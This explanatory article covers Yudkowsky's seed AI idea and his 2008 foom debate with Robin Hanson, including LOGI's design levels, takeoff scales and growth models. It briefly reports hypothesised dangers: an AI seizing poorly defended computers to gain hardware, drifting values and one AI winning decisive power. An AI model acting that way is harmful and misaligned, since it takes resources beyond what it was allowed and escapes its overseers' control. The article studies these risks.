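# Seed AI: Yudkowsky's self-improving AI and the Foom debate

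## What is a seed AI, and where did the idea come from?

A seed AI is an AI designed to understand and change its own workings, and to use each gain in ability to find the next one. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term in the late 1990s. He made building one the goal of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which he co-founded in 2000. Much of the later argument about seed AI concerns speed. If each improvement makes the next one easier, an AI of modest ability might far surpass human ability in a very short time, which is known as a hard takeoff or, more casually, "foom". In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length whether that was plausible.

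Yudkowsky (2002) gave his most detailed account of the design in a long paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI), which defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

Self-understanding means that the AI has a working model of itself. Yudkowsky grades models, from those that only register a thing, through those that predict it and those that guide choices about it, to those that allow deliberate manipulation of it. His example is an imaginary AI, Aisa, that uses heuristics, or rules of thumb. If Aisa can sense when it is using a certain heuristic, and notices that this tends to happen in certain situations and with certain results, it can predict its own behaviour. If it also finds that giving more computing power to one of its processes yields a useful kind of thought, and starts to supply that power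 whenever such thoughts would help, it is using its self-model to make choices.

In self-modification, the program rewrites its own code and its architecture, which is the way its parts fit together to think and learn. Humans can do very little of this. We can think about our thoughts, but we cannot inspect a single neuron by introspection, let alone rewire one.

A seed AI is supposed to improve itself recursively, which means improving the abilities it uses to make improvements, so that each improvement helps it make more. By contrast, a chess program that tunes its own judgement of positions gets better at chess but no better at tuning.

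### Good, EURISKO and the coining of the term

The argument for recursive self-improvement is older than the term "seed AI". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument changed little for decades. Yudkowsky complained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody had formally modelled the prospect of smarter agents producing still smarter ones.

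Good's argument starts with a machine already above the human level and doesn't include a way to reach that level. In *The Plan to Singularity*, posted on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky instead described a seed AI as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, then use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again.

Yudkowsky could point to one working program, EURISKO, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try next. Lenat built them so that the program could analyze and revise them too, so some of the heuristics were for improving other heuristics. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky ranked EURISKO above every other AI program yet written, seed AI or not, and cited its performance in fields from game-playing to computer chip design. By 2002 he was a little more guarded, and granted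 in LOGI that the results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. He complained that AI researchers had treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its parts. He guessed that this was because Lenat had not released the source code and the design was far too complex for anyone to rebuild in an afternoon.

The term was in use by 7 September 1998, when Yudkowsky announced a half-finished web document to a mailing list in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998). One of the document's alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs". The philosopher Max More had challenged the claim that human-level AI implies AI beyond the human level, and in response Yudkowsky set out to list every principle that would affect an AI's path from one to the other. When a reader asked the following June whether he had begun to build a seed AI, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed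 AI concept* (1999) that it was his life goal, but that he first had to make sure there would be a suitable internet and programmers able to code it.

On 24 November 1999, Yudkowsky claimed to have coined the term "seed AI", after another subscriber had compared seed AI to the evolution of life. His reply, *Re: AI* (1999), describes a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It keeps redesigning itself until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. With nanotechnology, it could presumably make its own hardware. Two days later, in *Re: seed AI* (1999), he acknowledged that researchers in artificial life might have come up with the same phrase independently and meant something quite different by it.

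The wording changed slightly over the next two years. The 1999 definition describes what the program can already do. By the spring of 2001 the Singularity Institute was using the three-part formula that appears in LOGI, which describes what the designers are aiming for, as in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Under the later wording, an AI that cannot yet rewrite anything useful may still be a seed AI if its designers built it with that goal.

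### From GISAI to LOGI

A second version of the 1998 document came out in May 2000. Yudkowsky announced it in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Two months later he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute's next statement of the theory was "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (GISAI), which an encyclopedia article about the institute, *Yudkowsky* (2005), dates to 18 May 2001.

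A month later, Yudkowsky relied on GISAI for the AI theory behind *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his near-book-length work on how to make such a machine benevolent. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* preserves several of GISAI's ideas, including a ladder of four abilities: represent, notice, understand, invent. An AI first needs data structures that can represent a thing. It then has to notice simple relations, enough to tell a meaningful pattern from random numbers, and after that to understand what the thing is for. It needs all three abilities before it can start with a goal such as rapid transportation and design a bicycle. The ladder was already in the table of contents of the 1998 document, so Yudkowsky developed the theory by revising it over several years.

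Yudkowsky's plan for starting to build a seed AI is clearest in *Milestones for GISAI*, posted on 5 August 2001 (Yudkowsky, 2001). The parts first had to work in isolation, and then work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose that thought in advance and debug the system until the thought occurred, but the underlying code had to be general, with none written specially for that thought. The work would then split into three tracks, for symbols, thoughts and deliberation. On the symbol track, programmers would hand-code a symbol for "three billiard balls", later delete it and get the system to form it again, and eventually have the system arrive at "number" unaided. EURISKO-style heuristics would run in the background throughout. Yudkowsky guessed that programmers could teach the AI tic-tac-toe only once it was producing real sequences of thoughts,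 a fairly late milestone.

LOGI followed as a draft in April 2002, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin included it in their 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*. The encyclopedia article describes it as a more developed version of GISAI's theory. The milestones post shows a change in terminology. Yudkowsky wrote freely of "symbols" in 2001, but he deliberately avoided the word in LOGI because AI researchers had come to use it for a bare label in a program, one that gets its supposed meaning only from its links to other labels. He wrote of concepts instead, and spent many pages on what they might consist of.

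These ideas were not based on a running system. In July 2001, the institute launched Flare, a programming language designed with seed AI in mind, but soon abandoned it. According to the encyclopedia article, a full-scale implementation was still in the future in 2005. LOGI is an argument about design that draws its evidence from psychology, neuroscience, evolutionary theory and the record of earlier AI projects.

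### The five levels

Most of LOGI is about general intelligence, which Yudkowsky regarded as the prerequisite for a seed AI. He divided it into five levels, each building on the one below:

- **Code** is the bottom layer, the program's ones and zeroes. In a human its counterpart is the neurons.
- **Sensory modalities** are modules comparable to the visual cortex. They pick out features in incoming data, and they can also run the other way and produce mental images. An AI's modalities need not copy human ones. Yudkowsky suggested giving it a sense for computer code, which human programmers lack.
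- **Concepts** are patterns that a mind abstracts from experience and can then use both to recognise things and to imagine them.
- **Thoughts** are structured combinations of concepts.
- **Deliberation** is the train of thoughts by which a mind works on a problem. People experience it as an inner monologue.

To show how the levels interact, Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb. In less than a second, he saw a pyramid with smoothed edges. His mind must have selected shape as the relevant feature of "triangular", rather than colour or line width. It must then have turned the flat triangle into a pyramid to fit a solid bulb, and rounded the edges because sharp glass cuts. The two-word thought had drawn on stored concepts, visual machinery and a memory of broken glass. Yudkowsky used the exercise only to introduce his terms, and said that it was not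 evidence for the theory.

Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level while leaving out the levels beneath it. He illustrated this with a research team that does not know how a processor adds. A processor adds two numbers by applying simple local rules to the 32 binary digits of each. The team sees only whole numbers, so it tries to store every sum as a separate fact, such as 2 + 2 = 4 or 21 + 16 = 37, which would take about eighteen billion billion entries. It is soon debating the "common-sense problem" for addition. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and could not prove that real AI had failed for this reason.

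The levels also depend on one another. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to the body, where the heart is not specialised for chasing prey, but a person without one cannot hunt or do anything else. He therefore rejected the hope of finding a single principle behind intelligence, a hope he called "physics envy". Physicists succeed by discovering one simple layer beneath many phenomena. AI researchers had tried to do the same with logic, parallel processing and neural networks, promising each time that the rest of the mind would follow. But everyone already knew that the bottom layer of an AI is ones and zeroes, and nobody knew how to arrange them. He added that building a "supersystem", his word for a mind made of many interdependent parts, would not be enough unless the parts were the right ones and did the right things.

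The diagnosis is reasonable for the AI of the time, and it counts against the particular theories Yudkowsky named. But it doesn't show that no simple method could ever build the complexity for itself. By his own account, evolution is an unintelligent process that did so, though it took a very long time.

### Primitive but not simple

Yudkowsky expected the first complete version of a seed AI to be "imbecilic", but he wrote in LOGI that "primitive does not mean architecturally simple", and that even a mind far below the human level might need a tremendous amount of working machinery. The common picture of a small program that starts with almost nothing and bootstraps itself to genius is therefore fair about the program's early ability but wrong about its design. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, comes close to that picture, describing a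 program that would probably begin with "a minimal intelligence" and evolve over many rounds of rewriting its code.

He also wrote that a seed AI is "not a workaround" for the problem of general intelligence, because an AI can't benefit from self-improvement until it has some intelligence to apply to it. He conceded that this leaves a chicken-and-egg problem, in which the AI is least able to help build itself when its builders most need the help. The next section explains how he thought an AI would get past that point.

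The order of construction distinguishes this approach. According to Yudkowsky, human ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence, which came last and builds on systems that evolved without it. An AI's designers, by contrast, can plan ahead and start with a crude version of every necessary part. From then on, whatever intelligence the whole system displays helps refine those parts.

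Yudkowsky did not rule out that a self-modifying system without general intelligence could begin open-ended self-improvement. In a table of assumptions in *Creating Friendly AI*, he advised designers to suppose that it could, as a safety margin, much as a bridge-builder assumes ten times the expected traffic.

### Yudkowsky's changing view of the danger

In the November 1999 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "certainly" not worried about a seed AI becoming a nemesis of humanity. *The Plan to Singularity* treats AI as a way to save humanity from nanotechnology, which he considered the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology did.

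By June 2001 Yudkowsky saw the AI itself as a source of danger. *Creating Friendly AI* is about producing AI that helps people and does not harm them, and in it he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake. He thought an extremely fast takeoff was most likely, and that it would potentially give the first self-modifying AI beyond the human level almost absolute physical power. Yet he sounded confident that the problem could be solved, and hoped to look back on a clean win "with plenty of safety margin". LOGI, a year later, is still hopeful in tone and lists many advantages that a machine mind might have over a human one.

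Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the deeper change in Yudkowsky's thinking between 2000 and 2003, when he came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. By December 2008, near the end of the exchange that became Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he expected an unfriendly AI by default. He thought researchers who only shallowly understood what they were doing would build it, its values would drift as it modified itself haphazardly, and those values would become fixed once it had learned to modify itself reliably.

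## How was a seed AI supposed to improve itself?

In the last part of LOGI, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if someone built a general intelligence, even a weak one, and it began to work on itself. He starts with the evolution of the human brain and the growth of human knowledge, two processes that had already sped up over time. In each, he separates an improver from a "content base", the material it works on. Evolution works on genes, and human brains work on knowledge.

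Evolution accelerated because one adaptation for language or intelligence made others possible, and human learning accelerated because learning one thing made it easier to learn the next. But the mechanism producing these gains hardly changed in either case. Evolution still worked by preserving random mutations that happened to help, and people built all of human culture with essentially the same brains. Yudkowsky calls such processes weakly self-improving.

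A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because its improvements would make the improver itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that works like this. He argued that human culture grew exponentially because a powerful and constant intelligence was working on it. A seed AI's intelligence would start out very weak and would change, so the history of culture gives no reason to think that the AI's growth must be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later. He expected the programmers to do almost all the improving in the early stages.

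In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that inventing science does not rewire anyone's neurons. He was replying to the many people who had told him that self-improving AI was nothing new, since humanity already improves itself. He thought people underrate the brain's own algorithms because introspection doesn't reveal them, and he wrote that you basically have to look at a chimpanzee to see what difference the circuitry makes.

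The distinction is harder to apply to an AI that learns from its own output. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), separates "genetic" self-improvement, in which AI produces better code and hardware designs, from "memetic" self-improvement, in which it accumulates reusable knowledge and tools, much as human culture does. The report classes AlphaZero as memetic because it trained on its own games until it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, while its underlying design stayed fixed. AlphaZero was only weakly self-improving if the improver is the learning procedure, but if the improver is the trained player, whose games supplied the next round of training, it got much stronger. LOGI's definition doesn't specify which of these is the improver.

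### Self-encapsulation

At first, the programmers alone create every component of a seed AI. Once the AI has improved a component, it is partly responsible for that component, which Yudkowsky calls "self-encapsulation". Anything that later makes the AI more intelligent, including further work by the programmers, gives it a chance to improve the component again.

In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagines asking a sophisticated AI to write a chess program. The AI uses what it knows about chess and programming to do this, but becomes no better at programming. He then imagines asking it for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is also an ordinary programming job, but the AI happens to use X for its own memories. If it finds a better algorithm, X+1, it can rewrite its own code to use it. If better recall also makes it a better programmer, it may then find X+2, or a flaw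 elsewhere in its design that it had missed.

The AI may also find nothing. LOGI states that a second round of improvement need not lead to a third, and that the effects will probably be small while the AI has taken over only a few small components. The 2008 post gives two examples of processes that stopped. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into faster machine code, can be run on its own code, but it gains perhaps 50% in speed once and never improves again. EURISKO improved some of its heuristics for improving heuristics, and these made a few further changes before the process stopped.

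Yudkowsky expected a newly built AI to stall in the same way if its programmers left it alone. His solution to this chicken-and-egg problem was to have the young AI start with very small improvements to minor parts of itself, with the programmers supplying a clear measure of success for each. Even this could be useful, because computers don't get bored with small optimizations as people do. As the AI advanced, it could work on its acquired expertise, then the mental talents behind that expertise, and finally the basic computing processes beneath those talents.

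He used the same layering to answer the objection that self-improvement is circular. The whole mind redesigns a process such as memory retrieval, which has no general intelligence of its own.

### Four scales of progress

Self-improvement could become noticeable early in a project without having a dramatic effect, so Yudkowsky wanted a more precise way to describe an AI's progress. LOGI has four separate scales for this, with stages he calls "epochs".

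| Scale | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of code | Rewrites code but leaves the algorithm unchanged, like a compiler | Changes algorithms to suit simple beliefs about what the code is for | Links simple measures of useful thinking to particular algorithms, so it can invent and test new ones | Understands how its code produces its intelligence, and can add a new kind of mental process |
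| Kind of self-improvement | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | Searches for improvements, at exponentially rising cost and within a limited range | Always has many improvements in view, but only the programmers open up new areas | Sometimes makes itself smart enough to see new kinds of improvement |
| Share of the work | Adds nothing beyond an ordinary compiler | Improves a few components without speeding up the project much | Does a significant share, but the programmers' creativity drives progress | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |
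| Overall intelligence | Tool-level: follows directly specified behaviour, or learns in one domain | Prehuman: a complete mind of sorts, but not a significant part of human intelligence | Infrahuman: broadly human in character, but much inferior | (none listed) |

An AI could be in a late column on one scale and an early column on another, although Yudkowsky thought that without significant general intelligence it would never get past the first stage of understanding code. At the second stage, an AI would have enough insight to see what two differently built "stacks" have in common. A stack is a store from which a program always takes the item it added last, and programmers can build one in several ways. In 2002 Yudkowsky considered this insight out of reach for any AI that had to work it out for itself.

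To illustrate overall intelligence, Yudkowsky said that a general kitchen robot might be a prehuman chef, but a toaster oven is not. He thought a worthwhile test of an infrahuman AI was whether people talking to it recognised a mind at the other end.

He also warned that an AI that can invent algorithms may invent bad ones, and that even an AI at the top of the code scale might produce nothing better than its programmers already had.

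Yudkowsky deliberately ends the list early. He points out its "visible incompleteness" and remarks that the missing stages were generally taboo within the field of AI. The scale for the share of the work leaves out the next two stages, an AI that contributes as much as its programmers and then one that contributes more. The scale for self-improvement leaves out open-ended improvement, which continues without any programmers. The scale for overall intelligence leaves out human-equivalent AI and "transhuman" AI, his word for AI beyond the human level.

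### Why programming might come early

Yudkowsky thought an AI could beat people at programming before it matched them in general. He argued that humans program poorly because nothing in our evolutionary past prepared us for it. He compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex who must work one pixel at a time.

His remedy was to give the AI a sense for code, which he had described in *What is a codic cortex?* (2000). A person reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe goes line by line, works out what each line does, and builds up an idea of the whole. In a large program, the reader soon loses track and ends up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. If a line failed to check for a null pointer (a reference to nothing, which can crash a program), the AI would notice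 the gap as readily as a person sees the edge of a knife. One way to build such a sense would be to run each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to see how it behaves.

The codic cortex would only perceive code, and writing code would still take concepts and thought. Yudkowsky did not count the chess computer Deep Blue as having a sense for chess, because it could win games by itself, whereas a sense is useless without a mind around it. The codic cortex was never more than a sketch, and today's language models have become strong programmers without a purpose-built module like it.

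Another reason was speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 could execute billions of steps a second. An AI might have to use much of this speed to imitate the brain's parallel processing, but Yudkowsky thought that its simpler, more routine thinking could still run orders of magnitude faster than ours. Compilers had already shown the value of speed and immunity to boredom. A human expert could still optimize a short, time-critical piece of code better than a compiler, but hardly anyone optimized the rest by hand. He expected a sufficiently advanced AI to optimize the higher levels of its design just as relentlessly.

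An AI could also add hardware. Yudkowsky compared this with the roughly five million years of evolution from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern humans. Brain size relative to body size tripled, and the prefrontal part of the brain doubled again compared with what is expected for a primate with a brain that large, a sixfold increase in all. Computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months, so a sixfold increase, or about 2.6 doublings, would take 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might get there sooner, since new funding could buy it hundreds of times as much computing power.

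The calculation is right, but it compares only quantities of hardware, and Yudkowsky granted that intelligence depends more on software. In another post from the debate, *Hard Takeoff*, he supposed that for an AI partway between brute-force search and human understanding, ten thousand times the computing power might make improvement only ten times faster. LOGI also lists advantages on the human side, including a brain with far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the day and a design that evolution had long tested.

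Genewein and colleagues list many of the same machine advantages as Yudkowsky, including processing speed, room to grow with better hardware, and the direct sharing of experience between AIs. They put more weight than he did on copying. A computer can duplicate an AI perfectly, memories included, and run as many copies as the hardware allows. Yudkowsky was more interested in putting all the hardware into one mind, on the grounds that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

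### The ladder and the dominoes

Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on what Yudkowsky calls the ladder question: when an AI climbs one rung, can it see enough new improvements from there to reach the next? He also compares the process to a row of dominoes, an image that dates back to the section on "domino enhancement" in his 1998 document. How many further improvements each one sets off matters much more than its size, and that number depends on how the dominoes are arranged.

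In LOGI, Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast progress would be beyond that point. Nearly 25 years later, Genewein and colleagues were no more definite, writing that AI capabilities might explode, taper out fairly quickly, or do anything in between.

Even if an AI could always reach the next rung of the ladder, it might not get very high. If its first improvement added 10 points on some scale of ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, it would keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total.

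The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper published by the research organisation Forethought, calls this the "generation time". If each round takes at least a month, the AI can complete no more than twelve a year. Its ability could still grow faster than exponentially, but it would be finite on any given date, however large the gains. For ability to become infinite in a finite period, the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many rounds into that period.

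The paper illustrates this with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. Nobody expects this literally, since making chips and training models will always take some time. But the model separates two things that the domino image conflates, how many dominoes fall and how long each takes to fall.

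Whether a seed AI's growth counted as exponential would depend partly on the scale used to measure it. Researchers usually rate chess programs on the Elo scale, on which their progress has been roughly linear, but the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds no agreed way to put numbers on intelligence as a whole.

### Would an AI pause at the human level?

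Yudkowsky was more confident that an AI would not stay near the human level for long. He argued that we find ourselves at this level because we belong to the first species intelligent enough to build a culture and ask the question, not because evolution had reached a limit on what it can do with neurons. Even if it had, we could infer little from that about what programmers can do with transistors. An AI at the human level could still gain hardware, speed or better code, and he considered it too great a coincidence for all these routes to be blocked at exactly that point. He thought the case was stronger still for an AI that could improve itself.

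He also doubted that a machine would have a human balance of abilities in the first place. He thought an AI could remain well below or well above human level, but not at a "human-equivalent" level. His argument did not depend on AI being easy to build. He believed general intelligence would be extremely hard to build, but still expected no long pause after that.

Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had taken the possibility of a pause more seriously. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), his reply to Max More, he allowed that an AI's progress could bottleneck "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels", since all humans have roughly the same intelligence and this might mark a bottleneck for minds in general. An AI might reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power, have no more computing power available, and be no better at optimizing its code than its creators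 were. It could then stay at that level through two or three further doublings of computing power. He thought such a pause would last ten years at most, and considered a sudden jump from below the human level to well above it more likely.

The argument from coincidence works well against the idea that a law of nature happens to stop minds at our level. It is weaker against causes that link an AI's ability to ours. A system that learns mostly from human writing may slow down near the human level, because people at that level produced the writing. Genewein and colleagues expect that going from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably require more than human-generated data. They think AI might produce the rest itself, through simulation and practice, and leave open whether progress will level off near the human level.

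The width of the human range also matters. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to get from beginner level to better than any human, though the early ratings are shaky. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the crossing at more than 30 years for the board game Go. Progress was much faster in recognising objects in photographs, where programs took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

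These were narrow programs that people improved, so we can't use them to test what a self-improving general intelligence would do. But Yudkowsky meant part of his argument to apply to any kind of AI, and the board games show that machines can take decades to advance from the level of a human novice to that of a human champion, even when nothing blocks their progress.

*Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, another 2008 post from the debate, made Yudkowsky's prediction easier to test by listing outcomes that should not happen if his analysis is right. In one, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In another, programmers push an AI that does little to modify itself to the human level and somewhat beyond, and its intelligence keeps rising smoothly, with no explosion. He allowed that programmers might bring such an AI smoothly to average human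 ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.

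## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they argued about seed AI in June and then at length in November and December. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should work on making it friendly. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously. But he thought it would probably come from whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer.

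Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-built AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for their book, reports that Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and Yudkowsky at more than 10%. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of foom objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local, with one project getting far ahead of the rest of the world combined. Hanson did not accept the argument for speed either.

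### Growth that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky illustrated that argument with a bond that pays $10 a year. Someone who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so the total rises in a straight line. Someone who uses every payment to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest, and the total rises exponentially.

Yudkowsky replaced y = f(t), where the amount y depends only on the time t, with dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of growth depends on the amount already there. For the bond, y = m·t becomes dy/dt = m·y, and the solution is the compound-interest curve y = e^(m·t). He thought strong self-improvement would add a feedback loop that history so far had lacked. He used these equations only to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue, and didn't think anyone could solve equations like them to predict a real AI.

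Yudkowsky took a second illustration from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. After 10,000 rounds, a pile that starts with 1,000 neutrons has two or three if k is 0.9994, but about 400,000 if k is 1.0006. He used k loosely for the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

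The time between rounds also matters. The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the doubling was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the gradual breakdown of fission products. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

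Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". He gave the self-optimizing compiler and EURISKO as examples of systems that flatlined. He thought an AI would improve at a pace people would find gradual only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

The claim is easy to test on the simplest equation of this kind, dy/dt = y^a, though neither man did so. Here y is the AI's ability, and the exponent a sets how strongly that ability speeds up further improvement. When the AI's ability doubles, it improves twice as fast if a is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if a is 0.5. The table starts each case at y = 1.

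| Exponent a | y at time 1 | y at time 5 | y at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite from time 2 | |

Every row has the feedback loop, but growth becomes infinite in a finite time only when a is above 1. When a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth doesn't stop in any row, because that would require the improvements to run out altogether, as they do for the compiler. Feedback alone therefore doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion, which also needs premises about returns, meaning how much further improvement each gain in ability produces.

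One of Yudkowsky's premises was that natural selection had pushed on brains with roughly constant force, and progress had not slowed down. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He thought it would be odd for intelligent designers to run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. Another premise was that an AI might suddenly get far more hardware, by renting it or by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. This could push a slowly improving AI past the critical point, much as adding uranium can make a nuclear pile go critical.

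Yudkowsky also had a reason to think the keyhole was narrow. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. A week and a century seem very different to a human, but they are only four orders of magnitude apart, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI's takeoff should fall between them. This argument is better than the one from feedback because it depends on the processor's speed and so applies whatever the exponent is. But it assumes that computing speed limits how fast the AI improves. If the AI has to wait for experiments or new chip factories, human timescales matter again.

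Hanson was not persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments. He wrote that he had yet to comprehend the argument from evolution. Yudkowsky also said that human thinking has many visible flaws, and that an AI could get past the human level just by correcting them. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

### Economic history as evidence

Hanson replied to the growth equations by arguing that an economy is already full of feedback loops. A larger population produces more inventors, and their inventions can support a larger population. Cheaper transport lets industries serve bigger markets and produce at lower cost. Dozens of such factors speed one another up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model with only two factors that reinforce each other can produce growth to infinity, but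 a real foom would need a loop much stronger than all the effects that dampen it.

Hanson counted only three sudden and lasting jumps in the growth rate over the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He saw an AI's ability to redesign its own mind as one more new factor, and most new factors had not caused a jump. He called this history a useful but weak guide. Three cases can hardly support a stronger conclusion, but the burden of proof is still on anyone who predicts a fourth jump.

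He also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the historical record. Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when a change reaches the process doing the improving, as sex did for evolution and science did for human thought. Hanson took this to mean that the first humans should mark a much bigger jump in growth rate than farming or industry. But the three jumps look similar in size. He didn't believe that writing had caused farming either, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

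Yudkowsky replied that population and output were the wrong things to measure. For example, if a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy, it may displace the old kind, and the land will then support fewer wolves. He wanted to know how fast designs improve, which he admitted is hard to infer from fossils or harvests. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to history, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky said he needed less evidence because his predictions were only rough.

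That is fair for a prediction as loose as "not gradual", but less fair for the claim that one project could overtake the world, which depends on the size and speed of the gains.

Yudkowsky complained that economic models contain only human minds. He asked whether the last fifty years would have gone the same way if the researchers had been running on the latest computer chips. Hanson pointed out that he had already published a growth model with machine workers that could be copied or sped up. The model treated all labour as a single quantity, as simple economic models do, so adding workers had the same effect as speeding them up. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many people do not achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as many years.

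He returned to the problem five years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he dropped the claim that recursion must go one way or the other and made the returns themselves the open question. He called them "returns on cognitive reinvestment": how much more thinking ability an AI gets by putting its existing ability into bigger, faster or better-designed minds. He described three cases:

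- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain costs exponentially more work. If a million units of work produce a gain of six, putting those six back in adds only a few millionths of a unit. Millions of artificial geniuses would achieve little more than one.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AIs gradually take over more of the world's thinking, and the economy grows faster, perhaps doubling every month to every year. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
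- **Explosion (k well above 1, with little delay).** One AI rewrites its software and acquires much more hardware without having to wait for new factories. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to invent its own manufacturing technology.

Yudkowsky still favoured the intelligence explosion hypothesis, but he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would rule it out. This improved on his 2008 debate with Hanson, when they had mostly argued over whose comparison was right.

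### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson opened the November exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself and, once its costs are low enough, to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

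The nearest real case Hanson knew was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including people who were designing better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Engelbart had foreseen such uses of computers long before almost anyone else, and had a skilled team working on them for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without becoming radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore questioned whether a small team's AI would do any better.

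Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never rewrote the brains of the people using them. Cutting and pasting makes typing easier, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of that work came from using a typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would really be 2%. The gain was too small to help much in building the next round of tools.

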